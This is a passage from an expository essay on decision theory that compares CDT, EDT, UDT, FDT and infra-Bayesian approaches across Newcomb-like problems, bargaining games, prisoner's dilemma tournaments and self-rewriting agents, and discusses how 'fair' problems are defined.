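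Under this method, the agent in Newcomb's problem supposes that the predictor has written down a policy, but the agent has no idea which one. If the agent then acts differently from that policy, the outcome counts as a contradiction in the model and has zero loss.

| | Predictor wrote "one box" | Predictor wrote "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction |
| Takes both boxes | Contradiction | $1,000 |

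An agent that maximizes its worst-case payoff can ignore the contradictions. Its worst case is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

### Pseudocausality

The method depends on a wrong prediction eventually producing a contradiction. That can't happen if the prediction is wrong only about a situation that never arises. A condition called pseudocausality excludes such cases, and Kosoy describes it as a fairness condition in the sense of Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*.

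Call a sequence of observations and acts a history. Let H(π) be the set of histories that have some chance of occurring when the agent follows policy π. Let C(π*) be the set of histories in which every act is the one that policy π* prescribes. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that

for every policy π, if H(π) is contained in C(π*), then π is also optimal.

An agent following a worse policy must have some chance of reaching a situation where the optimal policy prescribes a different action.

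Counterfactual mugging passes the test. The optimal policy is to pay, and an agent whose policy is to refuse sees heads half the time and refuses, which violates the optimal policy. Although the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, the coin does sometimes land heads.

Transparent Newcomb fails if the predictor is perfect. She fills box B if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.

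| If box B is full | If box B is empty | What the agent sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one | Takes one | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | Empty | $0 |

The top two policies are optimal. An agent with the third policy sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as the first policy prescribes. It never sees a full box, so it never departs from the first policy, yet it earns $999,000 less. The fourth policy is related to the second in the same way, so neither optimal policy meets the condition. An infra-Bayesian agent can't rule out that the predictor expects it to take both boxes on seeing a full one, because nothing it does with an empty box would prove that prediction wrong. It learns to expect an empty box, and under its model it has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind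 if the box is full.

Small changes to the rules make the problem satisfy the condition. Suppose the predictor leaves box B empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing B *empty*. The best policy is then to take one box if B is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing B empty does see it empty, so the disposition that the predictor responds to shows up in what the agent does.

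If the predictor sometimes errs, taking one box is also best by the agent's own model, given enough repetition. Suppose the predictor has a 1% chance of filling box B for an agent that would take both boxes, so such an agent sometimes sees a full box. In a single round, the model still gives no reason to prefer either act when the box is full. But if an agent would take one box, the pessimistic hypothesis that the predictor expects it to take both remains consistent with n rounds only if box B is empty every time. The chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 1% after 500 rounds.

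The accompanying theorem covers every repeated problem that satisfies pseudocausality. As the agent gives increasing weight to future rounds, the best result under its infra-Bayesian model approaches the best result in the actual problem, and policies that become optimal under the model also become optimal in the problem. So for a learner whose hypotheses include the right model, doing well under that model means taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying in counterfactual mugging.

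According to Kosoy, pseudocausality admits more problems than a causal decision theorist would accept as fair, but slightly fewer than FDT is meant to handle. A critic thought that a learning agent ought to solve the excluded problems anyway, but Kosoy suspected that this is provably impossible. To learn, an agent must discard any hypothesis that its observations contradict. In transparent Newcomb, an agent inclined to take both boxes would discard the true hypothesis on seeing a full box, and would then have no reason to take only one.

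A later variant, infra-Bayesian physicalism, doesn't have quite the same limit. According to Kosoy, an agent that follows it would take one box in a repeated version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, but would differ from a UDT agent on other problems. Suppose the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes one box, but the physicalist agent may take both because it regards the agent that pressed the other button as "not really me".

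Pseudocausality doesn't exclude evil problems. In these problems, each box pays a fixed amount to whoever takes it, so an agent with a worse policy visibly takes the wrong box. The theorem is still consistent with Skalse's proof, because the theorem assumes that the learner's hypotheses include a correct model of the problem. A problem aimed at the learner can change as the learner's choices change, and a full model of it would have to contain the learner, which is too large to fit inside its own hypotheses.

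### Environments that leave no regret

The 2018 post *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* tried to exclude evil problems by definition. Asymptotic decision theory is a procedure for an agent that faces a long series of choices and gradually improves its estimates of what programs will return. The agent considers several models of its environment, each of which takes an agent and returns a payoff. It discards models whose predicted payoffs don't match what it earns. It then picks the remaining model with the highest estimated payoff and follows the strategy that looks best in that model.

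The original paper on this theory counted every extensional problem as fair, including evil ones. In the post's example, Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent's procedure will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. After each round, the agent can work out what the other box would have paid, so its estimate for that box rises. It ends up switching unpredictably between the two.

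Let s be the share of rounds in which the agent takes the shiny box. "Always take the plain box" averages s × $1,000, and "always take the shiny box" averages $10 + (1 − s) × $1,000. The agent settles where these are equal, at s = 0.505. Either fixed rule would then average $505, while the agent itself averages 0.505 × $10 = $5.05. (The post gives slightly different figures, $502.50 and $5.025, which don't fit a $10 bonus.)

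The post's replacement condition is that an environment be "regret-free", meaning that an agent that optimises for it does at least as well as it would have by optimising for any other environment. The shiny-box problem fails this condition, since the agent would have earned far more if it had wrongly believed it was in a world that always rewards the plain box. If Omega instead predicts whoever is choosing, the problem meets the condition, and every procedure gets either nothing or $10. This resembles the proposal to test each procedure on the version of a problem that simulates that procedure.

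The post conjectured that if every model under consideration is regret-free, asymptotic decision theory does at least as well as the best strategy for each model that it never discards. Its author tried once to prove the conjecture and twice to disprove it, failed each time, and suspected that it was false. Commenters noted that the shiny-box problem doesn't defeat the original form of the theory, which defines the agent's choice as a limit that the environment may be unable to compute. However, the original proof of optimality contained an error and applied only under conditions so strict that they excluded even a game of predicting a sequence of bits.

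The new condition also refers to one particular procedure, so an environment can count as regret-free even if it is built to make a different procedure lose. The post considered making the condition relative to the agent being tested, but found that an ordinary fair game could then count as unfair relative to a simple agent.

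## Problems in which the better predictor does worse

In Skalse's boxes and the evil problems, someone chooses a procedure to defeat. An agent's way of reasoning can also lose it money when nobody set out to defeat it. In the best-known example, an agent does badly in Newcomb's problem because it has enough computing power to work out the prediction itself.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The example, Agent Simulates Predictor, comes from Gary Drescher. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision procedure and computing power, without running the agent's program. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

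1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether she has filled the opaque box.
2. It is now certain of the answer, whichever act it imagines taking. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better.
3. The predictor can foresee steps 1 and 2 without knowing what the simulation will show. She concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

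A weaker agent that can't simulate the predictor gets $1,000,000 if the predictor can tell that it will take one box. In the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, one participant was troubled that a human like him could win here while UDT couldn't.

A UDT agent chooses its policy without updating on what it observes, but it still uses whatever it can calculate. Here it can calculate the prediction, so the prediction can influence its choice even though the agent is supposed to choose its policy before it learns anything.

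*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, due to Slepnev. The agent can search through proofs of any length, but only from PA. The predictor can search only up to a fixed length, but she uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. If the box is full, the agent can prove this in PA by going through her search step by step. It then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both pays $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes is short enough for the predictor to find, so she leaves the box empty.

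If the agent and the predictor swap axioms and search limits, the agent can prove that the prediction will match its action. It then proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box. So the ability to determine the prediction independently of its own choice hurts the agent, not strength as such.

A commenter noted that the losing agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would earn nothing, and can't prove that it would earn a million.

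### Excluding the problem or solving it

In 2018 Chris Leong, a contributor to LessWrong, asked whether the problem is fair. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the predictor cares only about the agent's decision. In this version the agent's algorithm seems to matter too, because the predictor can reliably predict only agents that are simple enough for her to understand. If two agents both take one box but she can follow the reasoning of only one, they may get different amounts. Similarly, in the game that pays an agent only if PA can prove that it presses Left, two agents that both press Left may get different amounts.

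On the other hand, the predictor in Drescher's story correctly expects the UDT agent to take both boxes. An equally powerful agent would get the million if the predictor could tell that it would take only one box. That makes the loss look more like a fault in the agent than a penalty for its computing power.

Wei Dai replied to Leong that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that this one captures something about bargaining. Leong replied that real life can be unfair. Dai then asked why anyone would define a fair class that excludes the problem, since he thought some procedure could solve it without doing worse on other problems. He accepted that such classes help in stating technical results, but otherwise suspected that they were a way to justify not solving certain problems. He preferred to judge procedures by the problems they are likely to face.

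Leong's intuition was that a procedure that did well on this problem would do badly on some other problem. Dai replied that if one procedure does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, a third can identify the kind of problem and use whichever procedure suits it. Leong still thought that defining fair classes of problems was worthwhile, because one such class had led to CDT and another to TDT.

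Dai's combined procedure is plausible for this case because the agent can recognise the problem from its description before it simulates anyone. But Skalse's method applies to any procedure, so it also produces a pair of boxes that defeats this one.

Others in the discussion disagreed about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is formally a fair problem. One had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT and found that it fitted none of them. Another proposed a long series of such problems, in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. She will eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever code produces it, so only the policy matters and the problem looks fair.

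### When to stop calculating

A reader of *Another attempt to explain UDT* made the obvious suggestion that the agent should not simulate the predictor. The reply was that the hard part is finding a general theory that gives this advice by itself. The versions of UDT that existed at the time had no concept of "stop thinking". An agent that needs only a little of its computing power cannot use that fact while it is still searching for proofs.

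In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposed a way to build in such a stop. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, chooses a policy using those early probabilities, and only then does the rest of its thinking. When it chooses, it doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can still see that a policy of taking one box is associated with a full box. The predictor has enough time to work out which policy the agent chose, and she responds to that policy.

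Suppose the predictor fills the box if she thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box. The best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns an average of just under $1,000,050. If she instead fills the box in proportion to her confidence, the best policy is always to take one box.

Demski called this "a dirty trick", because it doesn't specify how early the agent should choose. An agent that chooses too early will have unreliable probabilities, but by waiting too long it would learn the prediction first. He had no principled way to find the right moment.

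Kosoy, who prefers to study repeated problems, doubted that an agent much more powerful than the predictor could be predictable at their first meeting, since it could work out her forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to. Kosoy then described how a learning agent might solve a repeated version. The predictor simulates the agent, and succeeds as long as the agent runs no program that needs more computing power than she has. After enough rounds, the agent can learn that the box is full whenever it avoids such programs and takes one box. It makes itself easy to predict because it gets more that way, and it can still use its computing power for other purposes.

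### A bargaining game

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game that is a simple form of the bargaining Dai had in mind. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing.

One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but she has heard that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. She writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so she gets nine times as much as the agent despite being the worse predictor. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that "increased predictive power can harm an agent".

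The human predicts fairly well, since she correctly forecast what the agent would write. But the agent finds out her number and adapts to it, while she reasons about the agent in general and doesn't adapt to anything. Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compared her choice to a binding commitment. If she wrote 9 in full view and left the room, she would get the same $9 from an opponent who couldn't predict anyone.

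The prediction doesn't have to be perfect either. That post shrinks the game to numbers from 0 to 3, with a limit of 3 on the total. The predictor writes 1 if it expects her to write 2, and 2 if it expects her to write 1. Let p be the chance that it foresees a 2.

Writes 1: $1 for certain

Writes 2: p × $2 + (1 − p) × $0

She should write 2 if p is greater than one half. An opponent that reads her slightly better than chance is already at a disadvantage.

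The game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A car with a rock on its accelerator never swerves, so it beats any driver who would rather swerve than crash. One objection is that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything, but a person who wants money can also follow a rule that ignores her opponent, and she keeps the money she wins.

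If both players try this, they each write 9 and get nothing. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists such "commitment races", in which each side tries to commit first, among the unsolved problems.

### The $9 rock

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses almost the same game, with numbers starting at 1, to argue that no procedure does best in every problem. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a collective name for TDT, UDT, FDT and similar procedures. The opponent in the game is an LDT agent that knows what kind of agent it is playing against.

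If the player is a rock with "$9" painted on it, the LDT agent's best reply is $1, so the rock gets $9. If the player is another LDT agent, the two agents are alike and have the same role in the game, so their expected payoffs are equal. They can get at most $10 in total, so neither can expect more than $5.

| | Against an LDT agent | Against a $9 rock |
|---|---|---|
| LDT agent | At most $5 | $1 |
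| $9 rock | $9 | $0 |
| CDT agent | $1 | $1 |

The CDT agent gets only $1 in the first column because the LDT agent knows that the CDT agent will adapt and so demands $9. Neither the LDT agent nor the rock dominates the other over these two problems.

An LDT agent can't get the $9 by turning itself into a rock or by building a robot that always writes 9, because its opponent would recognise the trick and refuse to reward it by giving in. Only a natural rock, whose number nobody chose with the opponent in mind, gets $9.

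The post then generalises the argument to any agent X, by asking what X does when it faces a $9 rock.

1. Suppose X always writes $1. Now let the problem be to play against X. By symmetry, X can expect at most $5 in this problem, while the rock gets $9.
2. Suppose X sometimes writes more than $1, and so sometimes gets nothing. Now let the problem be to play against the $9 rock. X averages less than $1, while a rock marked "$1" always gets $1.

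Either way, some rival earns more than X in some problem. Skalse reached the same conclusion using boxes whose contents depended on X's output. Here the problem is an ordinary bargaining game, and X earns either less than a rock would against a copy of X, or less than a more compliant player would against a rock.

### Accepting a bad split some of the time

Commenters replied that LDT agents needn't give in to the rock every time. They cited Yudkowsky's solution to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In his solution, the responder accepts an unequal split sometimes, so as to get something from it, but not often enough to make proposing it worthwhile.

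With $10 to divide, a fair share is $5. If the other player demands k dollars, where k is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/k, so the other player averages slightly less than k × 5/k = $5.

| Other player demands | Chance of acceptance | Other player averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Certain | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
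| $7 | Just under 5/7 | Just under $5 | About $2.14 |
| $8 | Just under 5/8 | Just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | Just under 5/9 | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

The responder also lowers her chance of accepting a little further as the demand grows, so that a greedier player does slightly worse. Nobody gains by asking for more than $5, but an opponent who sincerely has a different idea of fairness still reaches a deal most of the time. A responder who refused every split that gave her less than $5 would discourage greed just as well, but she would get nothing whenever an opponent asked for more than $5.

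In the bargaining game, this leaves the $9 rock with just under $5, slightly less than an LDT agent can get by asking for a fair share. The responder treats every demand for $9 the same way, so it doesn't have to find out whether the demand comes from a rock or from an agent that reasons.

The post already has an answer, because this responder falls under case 2. Against a real $9 rock, the responder averages about 56 cents, less than the dollar a $1 rock gets. The problem is fair by anyone's definition, because the rock's number is fixed and the payoff depends only on what the player writes.

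One commenter thought such a loss was harmless. If somebody put the rock there, the agent is really playing against that person, and refusing will discourage people from planting more rocks. If nobody did, the agent is just unlucky. This is a good defence of refusing planted rocks, but refusing a natural rock discourages no one, so an agent that knows the rock is natural should take the dollar. It then gives in to natural rocks but to no other opponent, which is how the LDT opponent already behaved.

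### Whether an LDT agent is a fair opponent

Another commenter objected that such an opponent makes the problem unfair. The opponent gives $9 to a rock but not to a reasoner who writes the same number, so the payoff depends on the player's algorithm as well as her choice. The commenter compared it to a game that pays $100 to everyone except those who have ever used LDT.

The author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is an unfair problem, LDT should be excluded from the class of fair agents. Calling LDT the best at fair problems would then be like calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises. The author made this precise by defining an agent as allowable only if playing against it is an allowable problem. The two-case argument then also applies to allowable agents.

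The rejoinder is sound. Suppose an agent X always writes 10 minus the number it expects from the other player. Any player who writes 9 against X gets $9, whether it is a rock or a reasoner, so playing against X is a fair problem. Against a copy of itself, X writes 5 and gets $5, because 5 is the only number that equals 10 minus itself. The rock that writes 9 therefore earns $4 more against X than X does, even though the problem is fair. The responder who accepts unequal splits only some of the time is also a fair opponent, and it loses to the $1 rock instead.

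An agent that can distinguish rocks from reasoners escapes this argument only because the fair class excludes games against that agent. This is awkward for functional decision theorists, who count the prisoner's dilemma against one's twin as one of their best cases. They need a rule that admits some games against an agent's own kind but excludes this one. The commenter's complaint is still relevant to choosing a procedure, because LDT agents will resist a $9 rock that someone builds to exploit them. The $9 that a natural rock gets is therefore no reason to build one.

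### Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent

In Dai's tournament, ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against one another without knowing who is who. There are no rocks or unusual opponents. The LDT agents cooperate because if one of them defected, they all would. The CDT agent defects and exploits them all.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, pointed out that the two kinds of agent don't face quite the same opponents here, since only the LDT agents play the CDT agent. He therefore compared how each kind would do in a tournament with 98 LDT agents. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

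| | With 98 LDT agents | With 98 copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| LDT agent | 196 | 196 |
| CDT agent | 294 | 98 |

Jaime Sevilla Molina commented on Yudkowsky's page that he couldn't see how LDT was losing, since a CDT agent in its position would defect and do worse. He was in effect comparing the agents in the right-hand column, where each plays its own kind, but Dai's example concerns the left-hand column, where CDT earns 98 points more.

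Yudkowsky gave two replies on behalf of LDT. In the first, he imagined a slightly different procedure, LDT-Prime, that doesn't regard its choice as tied to those of the other LDT agents. LDT-Prime would also defect and get 294 points, and it would still do better than CDT in other problems like Newcomb's. So the CDT agent benefits from being different from the other agents, not from the particular way it reasons.

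The worry about Alice and Bob, the TDT programs that differed only in a comment, applies here too. LDT agents that broke the link so easily would cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The reply also doesn't help LDT itself, which still earns less than CDT in the tournament.

Yudkowsky's other reply was that the tournament is unfair. The other 98 agents mirror an LDT agent's choice but not a CDT agent's, so the same act has different consequences for the two. He compared it to finding a $20 bill in the street when, two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output was to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill there. The CDT agent takes it, saying that Omega has gone and that anyone could have taken the money. The CDT agent considers the problem fair and thinks LDT threw away $20, but the LDT agent considers it unfair because the orphanage's fate depended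 only on LDT's choice.

The comparison explains the disagreement, but Omega singled out LDT and nobody in the tournament did. The LDT agents there are at a disadvantage only because they are so numerous. Yudkowsky conceded that the tournament seems natural or realistic in some sense, and that it is the sort of problem a causal decision theorist would say CDT is good for. He also accepted that the orphanage case technically refutes the claim that LDT gets rich in every problem that is fair by CDT's standards, and in others too.

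Dai thinks the tournament casts doubt on the idea that everyone has reason to become more like a UDT agent. A later reply under *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes a population of TDT agents in which a random mutation turns one into a CDT agent. The mutant does better than its neighbours, and should be careful not to turn back into a TDT agent or let one decide for it. The reply raises the question of how we know that we aren't in the mutant's position, but doesn't conclude that TDT is wrong.

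The TDT agents could all defect to keep the mutant from exploiting them. That might deter someone from adopting CDT, but it can't deter a mutation, and it would halve the TDT agents' scores. While they cooperate, a CDT agent earns one point more per game than they do, whatever the mix, because defecting gains a point against cooperators and defectors alike. If CDT agents spread to more than half of the population, the TDT agents would score higher by defecting. They would then defect too, and everyone would get one point per game.

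## Choosing the agent instead of the act

The mutant in that population never decided to become a CDT agent, but someone building an agent or rewriting herself can decide which kind to make. She would want to know what each kind would earn, and she wouldn't care whether it earned the money fairly. If a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to alphabetisers, the payment is an ordinary consequence of building one. We can therefore drop the exclusion of direct rewards and punishments if we evaluate agents instead of acts.

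### Acts, policies and agents

*Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, a post by Cole Wyeth, sorts theories of rationality by how much of the agent the world can respond to. An action theory treats the agent as separate from the world and identifies the best act. A policy theory identifies the best policy when other people may know part of it and respond to it. An agent theory identifies the best agent to build, taking into account everything about the agent, including its program and limited computing power. Wyeth treats CDT as an action theory and FDT as a policy theory. EDT can be either, depending on how one extends it to a series of choices.

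| What one evaluates | What payoffs may depend on | Advice about the alphabetical prize |
|---|---|---|
| An act | What the agent does | No act wins it |
| A policy | What the agent does or would do | No policy wins it |
| An agent | Anything about the agent | Build an alphabetiser |

The usual definition of a fair problem belongs in the policy row. Wyeth finds the assumption behind that row far-fetched when EDT relies on it: "why can the environment see the policy but not the program?" One answer, in some cases, is that someone who has watched an agent make a thousand choices can often predict the next one without seeing its code. But a predictor who simulates the agent needs something like its program, and she could then base the payment on the program instead of the choice.

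One way to make payoffs depend only on policies is to define a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff. The payoff can depend on what the procedure would do in any number of real or hypothetical situations, but not on its code. This definition excludes the alphabetical prize. The approach also requires that the agent's expectations match what actually happens to agents who use her procedure. UDT gives an optimal procedure for each such problem, but only if someone supplies the right prior probabilities. These differ between problems, so UDT doesn't provide one procedure that is best for all of them.

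Action and policy theories can disagree even if they answer different questions, because an agent's many choices normally serve the same ends. In transparent Newcomb, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box, but a causal decision theorist advises taking it. Somebody who accepts both recommendations plans to leave the $1,000 but will take it once she sees the full box.

Nobody has a general theory of the best agent. Wyeth points out that if the world is about to flood, the best thing to build may be a boat. The sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, discusses a framework by Orseau and Ring that treats an agent as a string of bits in a computer's memory and asks which string earns the most. Wyeth sees no reason to expect the same answer for every computer, since a program that does well on one machine may not even run on another. This obstacle to dominance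 is more ordinary than a mind reader, and it needn't concern a builder who knows which machine she is building for. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett asks more narrowly which procedure an AI might use, and proposes a version of CDT that evaluates policies and accounts for predictors and simulations.

### Rewriting oneself before a scan

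Suppose a TDT agent learns that she will face the Discrimination problem, in which Omega empties box B for anyone who runs TDT. Omega will scan her tomorrow, but tonight she can rewrite herself as a CDT agent at a cost of c.

| | Omega scans her current program | Omega scans her original program |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as she is | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rewrites herself | $1,001,000 − c | $1,000 − c |

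If Omega scans her current program, she should rewrite herself whenever c is less than $1,000,000. If Omega instead scans a saved copy of her original program, rewriting achieves nothing and she loses c. If she is unsure which program Omega scans, let s be the chance that it is the current one. Rewriting then gains her s × $1,000,000 − c on average, so if c is $50,000, rewriting is worthwhile when s is above 5%. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can all agree on this, because rewriting is an act that causes Omega to fill the box.

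It is harder to say what she should turn into. Suppose that she will also face Newcomb's problem next week, with a perfect predictor, and that she can rewrite herself only once. Her total earnings are:

Stays a TDT agent: $1,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,001,000

Becomes a CDT agent for good: $1,001,000 + $1,000 − c = $1,002,000 − c

Becomes a CDT agent until Discrimination is over: $1,001,000 + $1,000,000 − c = $2,001,000 − c

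A permanent change is worth at most $1,000 to her, while a temporary one is worth up to $1,000,000. The temporary change works only if Omega doesn't count a program that will later return to TDT as a TDT program. Otherwise, she pays c and gains nothing.

Yudkowsky described a temporary change of this kind in a case he called the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a mother $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. The superintelligence monitors her reasons, so taking box A in order to save her daughter doesn't count. A human mother may be unable to meet the condition, since people can't stop themselves from thinking about consequences. An AI that can edit its own code could add an exception telling it to choose alphabetically, without calculating anything, if it faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 that morning. Yudkowsky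 assumes that this would satisfy the superintelligence. He would think poorly of a procedure that didn't rewrite itself in such an emergency, though he doesn't conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational.

### Procedures that recommend their own replacement

Yudkowsky calls a procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem next week is in this position. Rewriting herself now to take only one box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it, whereas staying as she is will leave her with $1,000. Yudkowsky imagines Gloria, an agent who always makes the choice that pays best, and Reena, a CDT agent who doesn't know which problems are coming. Reena therefore resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem where payoffs depend on predicted choices.

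He allows one exception, a CDT agent so proud of her clear thinking that no amount of money could persuade her to give it up. (According to Yudkowsky, Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only the box with the $1,000.) She would be consistent, but only because she values having the procedure more than anything it could earn her.

EDT agents would rewrite themselves too. In Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda", a coin toss determines which of two sodas a person drinks. One gives her an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1,000,000, and the other gives her a craving for vanilla and comes with nothing. Eating vanilla pays an extra $1,000. Of those who chose each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda. An EDT agent who chooses after drinking calculates:

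Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate. If she can commit before drinking, her commitment is no evidence about the soda, so chocolate is worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, and she would commit to vanilla.

A CDT agent has to rewrite herself before the prediction is made if the rewriting is to affect it. Suppose a predictor copies her program on Monday and fills the boxes, and she first hears about this on Tuesday. Becoming a one-boxer on Tuesday can't change the contents, so she expects that it would cost her $1,000 as well as c. She will instead rewrite herself to take one box when a prediction depends on her new program and both boxes when it depends on the old one. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* calls the resulting agent "son-of-CDT" and describes it as somewhat like FDT. Son-of-CDT gets $1,000 from Monday's problem,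 while an FDT agent would have got $1,000,000. A builder can avoid this loss because she chooses the original program, just as she can when Omega scans original code.

A procedure that recommends its own replacement isn't necessarily mistaken. The Alphabetical Box makes nearly every procedure do this, so Yudkowsky treats reflective inconsistency as a fault only in fair problems. His argument against CDT therefore depends on excluding unfair problems, although a builder's choice of procedure doesn't. Parfit drew a similar conclusion about theories of what a person has reason to do. He called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should make themselves believe a different one, and he denied that this would show it to be false. On a theory that the stranded hitchhiker should pursue her own good, it can be right for her to become trustworthy and still a mistake to pay the driver afterwards.

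An agent also has to use her present procedure to choose the next one. Yudkowsky's Abby has a fault that makes her choose alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. Offered four lotteries, she takes an 8% chance of $100 over a 90% chance of $10,000, because "eight" comes first. The fault isn't active when she thinks about this, so she can still see that agents without it earn almost $9,000 more on average, and she can repair herself. But if someone offered her exactly four replacement procedures, she would pick the first in alphabetical order. A builder whose own procedure is sound doesn't have this problem.

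### Reading the theories as theories of commitment

According to a recent proposal, FDT and UDT aren't rivals of CDT, because they are theories about what to commit to. Suppose that a near-perfect predictor holds an embarrassing secret and will threaten to publish it only if he expects his victim to pay $100. Everyone agrees that she should commit herself to refusing, if she can, before he makes his prediction. The proposal is to generalise this into a single commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who makes this commitment will act as an FDT agent does, even when keeping it hurts her, but she doesn't have to claim that each act is rational when she performs it.

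The proposal helps with cases like one from Bentham's Bulldog, in which everyone falls into a deep sleep and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only the people it predicts would cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, which Bentham's Bulldog considers crazy because the person has already been awake for thirty years. A commitment theorist can agree that cutting off the leg then does her no good and still want to be the kind of person who would do it, if being awake is worth more to her than the leg. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes a similar point about MacAskill's Bomb case. It says that critics judge the outcome in the one unlucky situation while defenders judge the whole policy, and it doubts that the word "rational" can settle who is right.

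Some causal decision theorists already accept much of this. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to a 2004 argument by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind her future self. In his view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box, though a rational agent may end up taking one because she bound herself earlier. People may not have this ability. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that someone who "commits" today to washing the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. Supporters of the proposal answer that telling oneself to get up early sometimes works, but the same method may fail for harder commitments.

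The proposal doesn't fully deal with direct rewards. Committing to press Left doesn't win the alphabetical prize, so the agent would have to commit to a way of choosing, as the AI does in the Alphabetical Box. The general commitment also doesn't specify which commitments would have been good. That depends on which problems were likely beforehand. A commitment to one-boxing, for example, costs the agent $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge.

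### A weighted score

If the likelihood of each problem matters, the natural replacement for dominance is a weighted average. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes giving each problem a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplying each payoff by its problem's weight. Take three problems, and suppose FDT and CDT earn the same in all others.

| | Weight | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
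| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | n | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Prize for FDT users | v | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Prize for CDT users | w | $0 | $1,000,000 |

FDT's score minus CDT's is then

999,000n + 1,000,000(v − w)

If v equals w, the two prizes cancel and FDT leads by 999,000n dollars, however small n is. If n is 1%, for example, the lead is $9,990. But if n stays at 1% while v is 1% and w is 3%, CDT leads by $10,010. CDT leads whenever w exceeds v by more than 0.999n, so when Newcomb's problem is rare, w only has to be slightly larger than v for CDT to lead.

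The post argues that the prizes are symmetrical and should therefore have equal weight. It compares them to far-fetched reasons for torturing people, such as the possibility that everyone else's brain is connected to a being in another dimension that secretly enjoys pain. Nobody takes this into account, partly because the being could just as easily hate pain, and the two possibilities cancel out. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post likewise objected to his imagined law against believers in FDT, because one can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory.

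This is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about who might hand out prizes. But two problems aren't equally likely just because both are easy to invent, and symmetry can point to different weights depending on what one treats as interchangeable. Suppose 99 programs run FDT and one runs CDT. A mind reader who treats the theories equally, picking one at random and paying its users, makes v equal to w. If she instead treats the programs equally, picking one at random and paying everyone who runs the same theory, v is 99 times w.

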